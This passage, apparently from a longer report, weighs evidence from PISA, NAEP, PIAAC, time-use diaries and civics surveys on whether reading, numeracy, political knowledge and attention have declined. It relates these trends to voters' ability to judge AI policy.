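School closures don't explain the rest in any simple way. The OECD found no clear link between the length of closures in 2020 and later reading trends. Between 2022 and 2025, Sweden, which had kept its schools open, lost 21 points, while Costa Rica, which had closed them for about 20 weeks, saw no significant change. These changes can't show any initial effect of the closures, which would already have been in the 2022 scores. Jakubowski, Gajderowicz and Patrinos (2024) found that mathematics scores fell more in the period up to 2022 where schools had closed for longer.

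The pandemic probably explains a good part of the drop in mathematics scores up to 2022. It explains the decline in reading less well, because that decline began before 2020 and continued after schools reopened. The pupils tested in 2025 were about 10 or 11 when the pandemic began, so it could have harmed their learning later, for instance if they got into the habit of missing school.

### Who lost most, and on which tasks

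Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged pupils (the top quarter of a country's pupils on an index of family background) and by 4 points among disadvantaged pupils (the bottom quarter). Schleicher (2026), in *Insights and Interpretations*, calls this "a new phenomenon", since scores usually fall most among poorer pupils.

The gap between strong and weak readers widened slightly, even though weak reading increased more among advantaged pupils than disadvantaged ones. The share of advantaged pupils who read below Level 2, the OECD's baseline, rose by five percentage points to 16%, while the share of disadvantaged pupils rose by two points to 42%. Both trends are possible because family background accounts for only about 9% of the differences in reading scores.

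The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils may instead have narrowed because the index, which draws on parents' education and jobs and on possessions at home, sorted pupils less accurately in 2025 than in 2022. Some better-off pupils would then be placed in the lower groups and some poorer pupils in the higher ones, making advantaged pupils appear to do worse on average and disadvantaged pupils better. All three subjects show roughly this pattern. In science, disadvantaged pupils gained 5 points, which is within the margin of error, and advantaged pupils lost 8. The reading gap had also widened before 2022, so it narrowed by a more modest 11 points between 2018 and 2025. The index should be checked before the losses among advantaged pupils are attributed to causes such as earlier access to devices.

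Over ten years, reading scores fell more at the bottom than at the top. The share of pupils below Level 2 grew by 10 percentage points, from about 20% in 2015, while the share at the two highest levels shrank by 2 points, from about 8%. If the whole distribution had shifted down by 0.28 SD, the share below Level 2 would have grown by about 9 points and the share at the top two levels would have shrunk by more than 3. The top has therefore held up somewhat better than the average suggests, and a country that recruits its specialists from that group has lost less than the average decline implies.

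Newspapers quoted two figures, 20% and 29%, for the share of 15-year-olds who score below the baseline in all three subjects. The 20% figure is the share among those who could sit the test. The 29% figure also includes the 12% of 15-year-olds whom PISA does not cover, mostly those out of school or far behind, and is based on the assumption that they would all have scored that low.

In reading, pupils had the most trouble with long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, success rates fell most on tasks that asked them to evaluate a text or combine several pieces of information, and least on tasks that asked them to find a single fact. The OECD says in its public summaries that the skills most needed in the age of AI have declined most. But its detailed analysis finds that losses over the full period to 2025 are more even across types of task, though text length still matters a great deal. The invented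 article about an AI bill, which gives its key figure in the ninth paragraph, would be a hard task of this kind.

### What other tests show

Other organisations' tests of similar skills provide a check on PISA. The US government's National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests American pupils at about 9, 13 and 17. In 2024, reading scores at the two younger ages were 5 points lower than in 2019, and 17-year-olds had their lowest reading average since the series began in 1992. Mathematics scores at 13 were 8 points (roughly 0.2 SD) lower than in 2019, but had stopped falling after 2022.

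In mathematics, PISA and NAEP results are similar. American pupils' PISA scores fell 13 points in the round that spanned the pandemic and have been flat since (K-12 Dive). In reading, both tests show a decline, but at different times. American PISA scores barely moved between 2018 and 2022 and then fell 14 points, whereas more than half of NAEP's fall since 2019 had already happened by 2022. Sampling may explain some of this difference. Because of sampling problems, American pupils might be doing better or worse than their 2025 PISA results suggest (Chalkbeat, 2026).

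The IEA, an international research association, runs three more studies. One of them, TIMSS, tests mathematics and science at about ages 10 and 14, and follows what schools teach more closely than PISA does. Between 2019 and 2023, American mathematics scores fell by 18 points among the younger pupils and 27 among the older ones. The older pupils' drop was about twice the American loss on PISA. American science scores did not change significantly on either test. England's scores held steady or rose in both subjects, which fits PISA, where the United Kingdom's scores have held up.

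Of the 32 countries with comparable results in PIRLS, the IEA's reading test for children of about 10, 21 did worse in 2021 than in 2016. According to Schleicher, most of the falls in PISA reading followed falls in PIRLS at an earlier age. If so, part of the problem starts in primary school, before most children have their own phone or social media account, and is harder to attribute to either.

But children who were 10 in PIRLS 2021 were only 14 when PISA tested 15-year-olds in 2025, and they had just been through the pandemic. The ages match much better between PIRLS 2016 and PISA 2022. More countries improved than declined on PIRLS between 2011 and 2016, yet the children of 2016 did worse at 15 than the pupils before them. The two tests cover different sets of countries, so this is only suggestive, but it points to something that happened after the age of 10.

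ICCS, the IEA's study of civic knowledge among 14-year-olds, is the most relevant of these tests to democratic oversight. It covers how laws are made, what courts and the press are for, and why power has limits. Average scores rose between 2009 and 2016, then fell between 2016 and 2022. Scores dropped clearly in Denmark, Norway and Slovenia, which also had steep declines in PISA reading, but held steady in Estonia and Taiwan. ICCS has had only three rounds, so it cannot show a long-term decline, but the recent fall suggests that the losses extend beyond what PISA tests.

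Many tests show that reading and mathematics scores have fallen in many rich countries since the late 2010s, and that science scores have fallen less. The results differ on how large the decline is and when it began. Because the tests use different questions and samples, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by chance.

### Effort and hasty reading

Pupils may simply be trying less. In most countries, they said they put less effort into PISA in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. Hasty reading, meaning quick wrong answers, also rose from about 5% in 2018 to 9%. On a warm-up exercise in which pupils quickly judge simple sentences, the share of hasty readers rose from almost 7% to 11%.

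Pupils' effort can change test scores a lot. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave pupils in the United States and Shanghai a short mathematics test made of PISA questions. Some learned just before starting, too late to study, that they would be paid for right answers. The money raised the American pupils' scores but not the Shanghai pupils'. The researchers estimated that the extra effort would add more than 20 points to the American PISA score, about as much as OECD countries lost in mathematics in ten years. But the study covered only a few schools, and it measured a difference between places, whereas effort can explain a decline only if it has fallen over time.

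Hasty reading could explain roughly a third of the 25 points lost since 2018. On the illustrative scale above, a pupil who gets 60% of questions right loses about 3 percentage points for every 10-point drop in ability. If hasty answers rose by 4 percentage points, and careful reading would have made 60% of them right, rushing lowered the share of right answers by 2.4 percentage points, or about 8 points on the scale. This estimate is probably too high, since many pupils who rush would have struggled anyway.

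Other results also suggest that lower effort on the test doesn't explain the fall in reading scores. Hasty reading rose by more than 10 percentage points in Kosovo, the Dominican Republic and Bulgaria. Bulgaria's reading score has fallen steeply, but the other two have lost less than 10 points a decade. The same pupils take the science test in the same sitting, and the average science score barely changed between 2022 and 2025, while reading fell by 14 points. A general loss of interest in the test should have lowered both scores.

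A related explanation is that teenagers may no longer be able to concentrate for two hours. PISA allows a good check of this because pupils get the subjects in random order. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* compares pupils who took reading in the first hour with those who took it in the second. The second group scores more than 10 points lower, but it did in earlier years as well. In most countries the decline since 2018 was, if anything, larger among pupils who took reading first, when they were fresh.

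A second check used the science test, in which a quarter of pupils got the same questions at the beginning, middle or end. Results fell modestly towards the end, but countries where pupils tired more did not have worse trends. Pupils also did not become more careless with the questionnaire, as fewer of them ticked the same box for contradictory statements, such as feeling lonely at school and making friends easily there.

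Schleicher writes that the reading drops "primarily reflect a decline in focus and attention". The OECD's own checks support the narrower claim that pupils are less willing or able to work through a demanding text, from the first page, but are not tiring faster in general. However, scores within the reading test fell more in the later sections than in the early ones, so pupils may also have become less patient with reading in particular.

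Whether that lower effort is an artefact or part of the decline depends on the purpose of the measurement. Employers and universities use tests that have consequences, so for their purposes a score that pupils could raise by trying harder understates what those pupils can do. A voter reading about AI is in much the same position as a PISA pupil, with no consequences for doing badly, so for democratic oversight a lasting fall in effort is part of the decline.

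The comparison is limited because someone who finds a school test pointless may still read closely about a subject they care about. Researchers could learn much by repeating the cash experiment every few years. If payment closed most of the gap with earlier pupils, that would mean pupils still had the skill. Payment probably would not close the whole gap, given the fall in fluency on simple sentences and the losses among 10-year-olds.

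### Who sits the test

In several poorer countries, changes in which students PISA covers affect average scores. Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Lebanon, Morocco and Paraguay each raised the share of 15-year-olds covered by 11 to 24 percentage points in a decade, and the newly covered students tend to score low.

The OECD corrects for this by looking at the best quarter of the whole age group, including those not in school. Expansion hardly affects that group, because nearly all its members would have been in school anyway. As Paraguay taught more children, its average fell in at least one subject, but the score that this top quarter reaches rose in mathematics and science and held steady in reading.

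Rising enrolment cannot explain much of the decline in rich countries, where most teenagers were already in school. As for immigration, the OECD reports that changes in the student body do not account for the overall decline, and that the reading gap between immigrant pupils and others has stayed about the same.

Published scores could even understate the fall if countries now exclude more weak pupils than they used to. Schools may leave out pupils with severe learning difficulties or little command of the language, up to a limit. According to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, about a quarter of participating education systems exceeded that limit.

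### Phones and other devices

Phones are the most popular explanation, and the timing roughly fits, as reading scores peaked just as smartphones became common among teenagers. PISA also provides circumstantial evidence. More than one in four pupils say that devices distract classmates in most or all science lessons, and pupils in such classes do worse. The share of pupils who spend over an hour a day on social networks has risen by almost six percentage points since 2022. Pupils who have chatbots summarise or draft their schoolwork also score lower. This evidence is correlational, and pupils who struggle with reading may simply prefer phones.

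Studies of school phone bans provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, but their results conflict. *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016) compared exam results in English secondary schools before and after they banned phones. Results improved by about 0.06 SD on average and by about 0.14 SD among the weakest pupils, with no gain for the strongest. Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) tried to repeat the study in Sweden and found no effect. Even the average gain in England is less than a quarter of the ten-year fall in reading. But bans only cover school hours, so these studies could not measure the more plausible harm, which is that phones replace books in the evening.

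PISA shows that the habit of reading was weakening well before 2025. In 2018, more pupils than in 2009 said they read only when they had to, and pupils reported reading fewer novels, magazines and newspapers. Pupils who read longer texts for school scored higher, even after allowing for background, but this may be because good readers choose, or are given, longer books.

The strongest objection to phones as the main cause comes from comparing countries. Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026) reports that reading scores did not change in the United Kingdom but fell significantly in Australia, Canada and Ireland, although teenagers in all four countries have the same apps in the same language. Phones may still do harm in each country, but something else must determine how much that harm affects test scores.

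### Schools, and the countries that held steady

That something could be schooling. Teachers in an OECD survey said keeping order took 16% of class time in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. The share of pupils aged about 10 who miss school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. Reading scores tended to fall further in countries where the share of pupils reporting threats from other pupils rose more, with a correlation of −0.63 between the two changes. Reading scores also tended to hold up better where curiosity did, with a correlation of 0.54.

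Pupils who fall behind may lose curiosity and start making trouble, so these links could run in either direction. Three extra minutes of disorder in every hundred are also too few to set pupils back by more than a year of learning. Carl Hendrick argues that schools drill reading techniques and neglect knowledge. If he is right, results should differ widely between countries with different curricula. PISA does show large differences between countries, but it does not measure what each curriculum contains.

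The differences between countries are large. On the OECD's ten-year trend line, reading scores fell by 64 points in Iceland, 62 in the Netherlands, 61 in Slovenia and 55 in Finland, once seen as a model for other countries. They fell by only 7 in Japan, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, and by 3 in Singapore, which has the highest reading score. In Taiwan they rose by 14. These are all rich places where nearly every teenager has a phone. A worldwide change in young minds would be unlikely to lower scores by more than half a standard deviation in some of them while sparing others.

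Türkiye is the OECD's biggest success, with an upward trend of 62 points in science and 34 in reading. These figures slightly overstate its progress, because 2015 was an unusually bad year for the country. Its reading score was 472 in 2025, about the same as its 475 in 2012, but most of the OECD has not held level over that period. The United Arab Emirates, Montenegro, Qatar and the Slovak Republic also cut their share of weak pupils in science over the decade while raising their share of strong ones.

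Low scores at 15 are not necessarily permanent. The OECD tested other people born in the same years as the students who took PISA in 2009. In many countries, including Finland and the Netherlands, they read better at about 30 than the students had at 15.

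## Adults: literacy, reading habits and knowledge of public affairs

Most voters left school years ago, so pupils' test scores are at best an early sign of how an electorate's skills will change. Adults may have lost the skills they had at 15, or gone on learning, as the Finnish and Dutch pupils of 2009 did. OECD tests of adults' literacy and numeracy show declines in some countries and gains in a few. Statistical agencies' surveys of how people spend their day show Americans reading for pleasure less often. Pollsters' quizzes about politics and science, which are mostly American, give little sign of a decline.

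### How the OECD tests adults

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, or PIAAC, is the closest equivalent to PISA for people aged 16 to 65. An interviewer visits each participant at home and asks about their education, work and background. The participant then solves reading and arithmetic problems on a tablet while the interviewer supervises. The test starts with a few easy questions, and anyone who fails them gets only the simplest tasks, such as picking out the largest of several numbers.

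PIAAC scores run from 0 to 500, with a standard deviation of about 50 points, so a change of 10 points is about 0.2 SD, twice what it would be on PISA. The second cycle of the survey, in 2022 and 2023, covered 31 countries and economies. Twenty-seven of them had also taken part in the first cycle, most of them in 2011 and 2012. (For Belgium and the United Kingdom, only Flanders and England took part.)

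In July 2026 the OECD used these data again in a report on adults with weak skills. Its first chapter, *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, counts people as low-skilled if they score at or below Level 1, the second lowest of six levels, in either literacy or numeracy. They typically struggle to find one explicitly stated fact in a short text or to fill in a basic form. On average 31% of adults in OECD countries fall into this group. The share ranges from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile, and is 37% in the United States. About a tenth of this group never took the test, often because they did not speak the language, so the OECD estimated their scores from their background.

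Adults at Levels 2 and 3 can follow a document of several pages and check a claim made with numbers. Reading the invented article about an AI bill, in which accidents rise from eight to twelve, requires roughly that level of skill.

### What changed over the decade

Average literacy scores rose in 2 countries, held steady in 14 and fell in 11, according to the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*. Finland gained 15 points and Denmark 9. Korea lost 23, Lithuania 28 and Poland 31, though the OECD advises caution about the Polish figure. Average numeracy scores rose in 8 countries, held steady in 12 and fell in 7.

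The declines are largest among the weakest readers. The gap between the top and bottom tenths of adults widened in 17 countries for literacy and in 13 for numeracy. In the United States, Japan, Italy and several other countries, scores fell in the bottom tenth and did not change in the top tenth, so more voters there would struggle with a newspaper article.

Over a longer period the changes look modest. An earlier survey tested adults in many of the same countries between 1994 and 1998, and in all but two of them average literacy has stayed within 20 points of its 1990s level. Scores in Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands have barely changed in three decades. American scores held steady until the first cycle of PIAAC and have fallen since. The OECD advises caution with these comparisons because the earlier survey was on paper and had looser quality controls.

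The fall that Burn-Murdoch noted across every age group looks less uniform in individual countries. Among people aged 16 to 24, literacy rose in England, Finland and Norway and fell in eight countries. Among those aged 55 to 65, it rose in four countries and fell in twelve. Numeracy fell at every age only in Hungary, Lithuania, Poland and the Slovak Republic, though New Zealand came close.

The gains among young Finns and Norwegians are surprising because PISA reading scores in both countries have dropped steeply. Timing is part of the explanation, since more than half of those aged 16 to 24 in 2023 had turned 15 before 2019, and most of the fall in PISA reading came after 2018. Some may also have caught up after leaving school. Effort may differ too, because it is harder to click through a test at random with an interviewer in the room than in a school hall. PIAAC may therefore come closer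 than PISA to measuring what young people can do when they try.

The OECD also compares how people born between about 1958 and 1968 scored in 2012 and 2023. Their scores fell by some 40 points in Korea and Poland and by 11 points in Flanders, and stayed about the same in Denmark, Germany and Sweden. The OECD calls this an ageing effect and suggests that investment in skills can delay the loss. But the comparison also reflects anything else that changed for everyone between the two dates, including the test itself. Biological ageing should not differ that much between rich countries, so a loss of 40 points more likely reflects differences in work and training, or measurement problems.

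### Ageing and migration

Most of these countries' populations have also aged, and immigration has increased. Older adults and immigrants tend to score lower. To remove the effect of these changes, the OECD reweights the 2023 sample to match the first cycle's mix of ages, genders and immigrant backgrounds. For example, if people aged 55 to 65 made up 20% of adults in the first cycle and 25% in 2023, each of them in the 2023 sample counts as 0.8 of a person.

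Population ageing alone lowers a country's average literacy score only slightly. Suppose adults under 55 average 280 points, older adults average 255, and neither average changes. If older adults grow from 20% to 25% of the adult population, the national average falls from 275 to about 274. Few countries aged faster than that over the decade, so larger falls need another explanation, which may be migration or a real loss of skill.

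In some countries the adjustment matters a good deal. Austria's fall in literacy shrinks from 11.9 points to 5.6 and France's from 6.7 to 5, and neither is then statistically significant. Norway and Sweden turn from no change to a gain. Applying all the reversals that the OECD names gives these counts:

| | Rose | Held steady | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, as measured | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| Literacy, same population mix | 4 | 14 | 9 |
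| Numeracy, as measured | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Numeracy, same population mix | 13 | 9 | 5 |

With the population mix held constant, numeracy improved in more countries than it declined, but the reverse was true of literacy. The numeracy result is evidence against the idea that rich countries are getting worse at all kinds of thinking.

The share of low-skilled adults increased in 11 of the 27 countries and fell only in Denmark and Finland. After reweighting, it fell in seven countries: Canada, Chile, Denmark, England, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Reweighting made almost no difference in Czechia, Hungary and the Slovak Republic, and the OECD concludes that skills there have weakened across the board. Schleicher writes in his foreword to the OECD's full report, *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026), that the share of low-skilled adults "has grown over the past decade". That is true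 of the 11 countries, but the share did not change significantly in most of the others.

The reweighting does not adjust for education. In almost every country a larger share of adults now has a degree or similar qualification, so the falls would look larger with education held constant. Literacy among degree-holders fell in 13 countries and rose only in Finland. But as with the American IQ data, that may only reflect the larger number of people who now get degrees.

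None of these figures describes voters exactly. PIAAC tests no one over 65, though older people usually vote at higher rates than the young. It also tests foreign residents, many of whom cannot vote in national elections. A fall in scores that comes mainly from recent immigration matters for schools and employers, but it lowers the average skills of the electorate only as those immigrants become citizens.

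### Can the two cycles be compared?

The OECD kept many of the original questions to put both cycles on one scale, and its margins of error allow for linking error, as PISA's do. But the way people took the test changed. In the first cycle they used a laptop, or paper if they preferred, as about a quarter did. In the second everyone used a tablet. A trial beforehand supported the comparison, but tablets may still have put off older people more than younger ones. The reading questions also now include more digital texts with several sources, and put more weight on judging whether information is accurate.

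A less visible change affects the scores of the weakest readers. In the first cycle, people who failed the opening questions received a score based on those questions and their background. In the second, the OECD also counted how they did on the simplest tasks. It considers the effect on national averages negligible but warns about groups with many such people. The bottom tenth of adults is such a group, so the widening gap is one of the findings the change is most likely to have affected. The change is unlikely to explain all of the widening, because in many countries scores also fell at the 25th percentile, where most people took the full test.

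Many people invited to take part in the survey refuse. The OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* reports that response rates ranged from 27% in Denmark to 73% in Korea, against a target of 70%, and were lower than in the first cycle. Statisticians gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, and when they tried other weights, the average scores changed by less than four points. Weights can correct for differences in age or schooling, but not for the possibility that, among people of the same age and schooling, those who like tests are more likely to agree to take one. This uncertainty applies to gains as well as losses, since Denmark and Finland, the only countries where literacy rose, had response rates of 27% and 34%.

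The most awkward problem is with the interviewers. The OECD's *Reader's guide* reports that people who rushed, skipped many questions or failed easy ones despite a good education were clustered around a few interviewers in six countries (Israel, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland, the Slovak Republic and Spain). Statisticians left the suspect cases in all six countries out of the model that turns answers into scores. They also deleted hundreds of sets of answers from Israel and Poland, where some interviewers had broken the rules or completed implausibly many interviews. One Polish interviewer had invented seven cases.

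Five of these six countries are among the 11 where literacy fell, including three of the four with the largest falls. The suspect cases may therefore have contributed to the measured decline, but they are too few to have caused it alone. In Lithuania, they number 406 out of about 6,200. To lower the national average by 28 points, their scores would have to be over 400 points too low on average, which is hardly possible on a 500-point scale. In Poland, with 774 suspect cases out of about 5,000, the scores would have to be about 200 points too low on average to explain the fall.

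A wider loss of effort could lower a country's scores, though, and Poland shows signs of one. The OECD found further unusual cases there that did not cluster around any interviewer. It kept them in the data, but warns that they may have a significant effect on the country's results. *Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?* (Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś, 2026) reports that the share of very rapid answers to literacy questions rose from 0.4% to 6.2% between the cycles, and the share of questions left blank from 5.6% to 14.2%. Wrong answers did not increase, so Poles were more often giving up on texts or not starting them.

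Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś also compared people who lived in the same locality but had different interviewers. The interviewer's identity accounted for 15 to 18% of the variation in scores, when in principle it should account for almost none. They cannot tell careless interviewers from careless respondents, and they do not try to correct the Polish figure, which they still regard as a substantive finding. Their slides also show that the size of the fall depends on how statisticians treat rushed answers. A blank answer, like a hasty one in PISA, could mean that the person was unable to answer or didn't care to.

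Literacy clearly declined in Czechia, Hungary, Korea and the United States. This excludes the countries with suspect interviewers, as well as Austria and France, where the fall is no longer significant after reweighting. Korea's decline is the most convincing because it is large and comes with the highest response rate of all. The American figure is based on a response rate of 28%. This reading is strict, and some of the excluded declines are probably real. Even so, a fall in adult literacy is well established in only a minority of countries, and the survey gives no good reason to assume one elsewhere.

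### Reading for pleasure

Reading skills need practice, and many people worry that adults no longer get it. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people to account for everything they did from 4 a.m. one day to 4 a.m. the next. This method relies much less on memory, and on the honesty of people who feel they ought to read more, than asking how many books someone read last year.

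The study covers 236,270 people aged 15 and over from 2003 to 2023, excluding 2020. The share who read for pleasure on a given day fell from a peak of 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, counting books, magazines, newspapers, e-readers and audiobooks. Those who did read spent an average of an hour and 37 minutes on it in 2023, up from an hour and 23 minutes in 2003. Averaged over everyone, including those who did not read, reading time fell from 23 minutes a day to 16, or about 30%.

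Reading has become more concentrated among educated people. In 2023, people with a postgraduate degree were 2.8 times as likely to read on a given day as people who had not gone beyond high school, and the gap had grown over the previous two decades. American literacy scores also diverged, falling among the lowest scorers and holding steady among the highest. Daily reading fell more steeply among people over 65 than among the young, who read much less to begin with, and smartphone habits formed in childhood cannot explain the steeper drop among older people.

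The diaries have weak points. Bone and colleagues think the survey probably missed people reading news or blogs online, because its coders may have filed that under computer use. Until 2006 the survey counted Bible reading as reading for pleasure, then reclassified it as religious practice, which would make the early part of the fall look slightly larger. The response rate also dropped from about 58% to 36%. Other surveys give conflicting results. The share of American adults who told the National Endowment for the Arts that they had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 49% in 2022, while Pew Research Center surveys found about 75% reading a book in any format in both 2011 and 2021. The yearly and daily figures could both be right if people who used to read every evening now read only on holiday.

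Canada's national time-use survey also asks about a single day, but it counts online reading. *Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada* compares the survey's results from 1986 to 2015. Reading time among people under 50 stayed about the same or fell only slightly. It fell by about 18 minutes a day among those aged 50 to 64 and by about 12 among older people. So when a survey counts online reading, much of the decline among younger adults may disappear. However, younger Canadians' reading time had little room to fall, since people aged 18 to 49 were reading for only about 12 minutes a day in 2015. The series also stops before the years when American reading reached its lowest point.

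People can read fewer books without reading less overall. Someone who has replaced a newspaper with an hour of articles and messages on a phone may read as many words as before. But people probably get less practice with long texts, and the PISA results suggest that pupils have particular difficulty with these.

It is harder to say whether adults lose skill because they read less for pleasure. The OECD finds that most low-skilled adults can understand basic sentences but read them with effort, and practice tends to build fluency. However, Bone and colleagues cite evidence that reading for pleasure in the United States has been declining since the 1940s. For most of that time IQ scores were rising, and American adult literacy was steady from the 1990s to about 2012. If reading fewer books damaged these abilities quickly, the damage should have shown up earlier, unless longer schooling was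 hiding it. The influence may also run the other way, because people who find reading hard avoid it. Time diaries cannot separate these explanations, because each person fills in only one and takes no reading test. The fall in reading for pleasure is therefore only weak evidence that adults have lost skill, though it is good evidence that their habits have changed.

### Knowledge of politics

Reading tests do not measure knowledge, which is also part of epistemic capacity. The reader in the invented example who took "goes to committee" to mean that the matter was settled understood the words but did not know the procedure.

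The longest comparison comes from the United States. In a 1989 telephone survey of 610 adults, Delli Carpini and Keeter repeated 14 questions that the polling firm Gallup had asked between 1945 and 1957 (*Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics*, 1991). The share answering correctly rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on eight questions, barely changed on three, and fell by 5, 9 and 10 points on the other three. With a sample of 610, a difference of 4 or 5 points could be chance, so the results are best described as a small improvement overall.

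Americans in 1989 had spent far longer at school than their grandparents, and people with more schooling know more about politics, so it was disappointing that the public's overall knowledge had stayed about the same. When Delli Carpini and Keeter compared people with the same level of education, knowledge had fallen on most questions. Schools may have taught less about government, or a high school diploma may no longer have marked out the keenest students. The explanation matters less for the electorate as a whole, because more schooling and lower knowledge at each level of education roughly cancelled out.

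The Pew Research Center repeated the exercise in 2007 with questions first asked around 1989, before cable news and the internet had spread. The results were again mixed: fewer people could name the vice president (69%, down from 74%) or their state's governor (66%, down from 74%), but more knew which party controlled the House of Representatives. Overall, the public seems to have been about as well informed as before, despite a huge increase in the supply of news.

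The best-known series for recent years is the civics survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania publishes every September. *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults could name all three branches in 2026. Only 29% mentioned freedom of the press when asked which rights the First Amendment protects.

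These low figures do not show a decline. The share who could name all three branches of government was 66% in 2023, 65% in 2024, 70% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. *Americans' Knowledge of Civics Increases* (2025) reported the five-point rise, but the equal fall a year later was not statistically significant. The survey samples about 1,000 people, so a five-point change is near the limit of what it can detect.

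The series cannot go back further than 2023 either, because that year the Annenberg Public Policy Center moved from telephone interviews to online questionnaires. Its *Many Don’t Know Key Facts About U.S. Constitution, Annenberg Civics Study Finds* (2023) warns against comparing the results with earlier years. The centre had tried both methods in 2022, and people online generally did better. They may have had more time to think, or some may have looked up the answers, though the centre took steps to discourage that. The full series therefore shows a jump in civic knowledge that came largely from the change of method.

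Older Americans know more about politics than younger ones. Pew Research Center's *Older adults are more likely to correctly answer factual questions about politics* found this in September 2025 even among people equally engaged with news and civic life. A single survey cannot show whether younger people will catch up. Scores in the civics study of 14-year-olds fell between 2016 and 2022, which is some reason to doubt that they will, but people have always gained much of their political knowledge after they begin to vote.

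### Knowledge of science

The long-term trend in scientific literacy is upward. The American political scientist Jon Miller has measured what he calls civic scientific literacy since the 1980s. He surveys people on basic ideas such as molecules, DNA and radiation, and sets the pass mark at about the level needed to read the science pages of *The New York Times*. Roughly 10% of American adults reached it in 1988 and 28% in 2008. Miller attributes most of the rise to American universities, which, unlike many in Europe, require students of history or business to take science courses.

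The series depends heavily on how many people go to college, so it could flatten once enrolment stops growing. It also measures school science, and someone who can explain what a molecule does may know nothing about how companies train or test an AI model. Still, the rise came during decades when fewer Americans were reading books, which suggests that adults can get better at following technical news when education gives them the vocabulary.

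### Which measure bears most on judging policy

Reading for pleasure is the least directly relevant of the three to oversight of AI. A person can judge an AI bill well without reading novels, and someone who reads thrillers every night may never look at the news. Reading for pleasure matters because it might affect reading skill over many years.

Literacy and numeracy are more relevant, especially for a subject as new as AI, because few people have any prior knowledge of it, so most have to work from the text in front of them. But PIAAC tests people who have agreed to sit down with an interviewer, so it measures something close to the most they can do. Voters may judge the bill far less well than their scores suggest they could.

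Adults' basic skills are less closely linked to politics than official warnings imply. Schleicher's foreword says that democratic participation weakens when many adults lack basic skills. In the chapter that tests this claim, 16% of low-skilled adults feel that people like them have a say in what the government does, compared with 18% of medium-skilled adults. In Israel and Poland, low-skilled adults are more likely to feel this. The gaps are larger for volunteering (23% against 33%) and trust in other people (25% against 35%). These figures compare different people at one point in time, and the gaps partly reflect age, income and health.

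Of the three measures, political knowledge bears most directly on judging policy because it is the only one that concerns public affairs. It also reflects typical performance, since people don't study for a pollster's quiz and answer from what they have picked up in everyday life. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, then director of the Annenberg centre, argued in 2023 that people who do not understand the powers of each branch of government will have trouble holding leaders to account. Naming the branches is a crude test of that understanding and would not help anyone decide whether accident reporting makes AI safer, but it does indicate whether a voter would know that a court or a committee could still change the outcome.

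The evidence of decline is weakest for political knowledge, but the record has a gap between 2007 and 2023, when Americans' reading and literacy were falling. Pew's comparison with 1989 ends in 2007, the year the first iPhone went on sale, and Annenberg's comparable figures begin in 2023.

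## Attention spans: laboratory tests, logged behaviour and self-reports

The record of Americans' political knowledge has a gap from 2007 to 2023, which covers the years when smartphones spread. Attention is the ability people most often say phones have damaged. Scientific American's *How to recover your shrinking attention span* (2026) describes a 2021 survey of more than 2,000 British adults in which almost half felt that their attention span was shorter than it used to be.

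People use the phrase "attention span" for at least three measurements. Psychologists test how well someone concentrates on a dull task in a laboratory. Other researchers log how long office workers stay on one screen before moving to another. Pollsters ask people whether they have trouble concentrating. The results need not agree. Laboratory tests come close to measuring a person's best performance, while logs record typical performance, so a worker who changes windows every 40 seconds may still score well in the laboratory. The same worker may also tell a pollster that they have no trouble concentrating.

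### Laboratory tests

The d2 test, which dates from 1962, has one of the longest records. A person looks at lines of the letters d and p, with small dashes above and below them, and crosses out every d that has exactly two dashes. Each line has 47 letters, and after 20 seconds the person must move on to the next, usually without finishing. The main score, concentration performance, is the number of letters crossed out correctly minus the number crossed out by mistake.

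*Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023) combines average scores from earlier studies, covering 287 samples and 21,291 healthy people tested between 1990 and 2021. When the averages were plotted by year of testing and a line was fitted that gave larger samples more weight, adults' concentration scores rose slightly. The year of testing accounted for about 5% of the differences between samples.

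The gain is not robust. Ordinary regression squares each sample's distance from the line, so outliers can strongly affect the result. When the researchers used a method less sensitive to outliers, the gain was no longer statistically significant. In samples from Germany, Austria and Switzerland alone, the slope was about half as steep and could have been due to chance. Andrzejewski and colleagues still describe the result as a Flynn effect for attention, which is more than these checks support. A second score, which also penalises missed letters, if anything fell slightly among adults.

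Children's concentration scores did not change significantly, but their estimated yearly gain was almost the same as the adults' and about twice as uncertain, so the data can hardly distinguish a small gain from no change. Children also seemed to work faster and make more mistakes over time, which the researchers interpret as a more impulsive way of taking tests. That would fit the hasty reading the OECD found in PISA. But the rise in errors is based on only about 33 samples, and it disappears both in the outlier-resistant analysis and among German-speaking children.

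The samples are also mixed, since they include whoever took part in studies that happened to use the test. Where a study did not give the year of testing, the researchers assumed it was two years before publication. The fourteen lines of the original test take less than five minutes, so the results cannot show whether people find it harder to read for an hour. But they make a large fall in short-term concentration unlikely, at least among adults, since the main score points towards improvement in every version the researchers report in detail.

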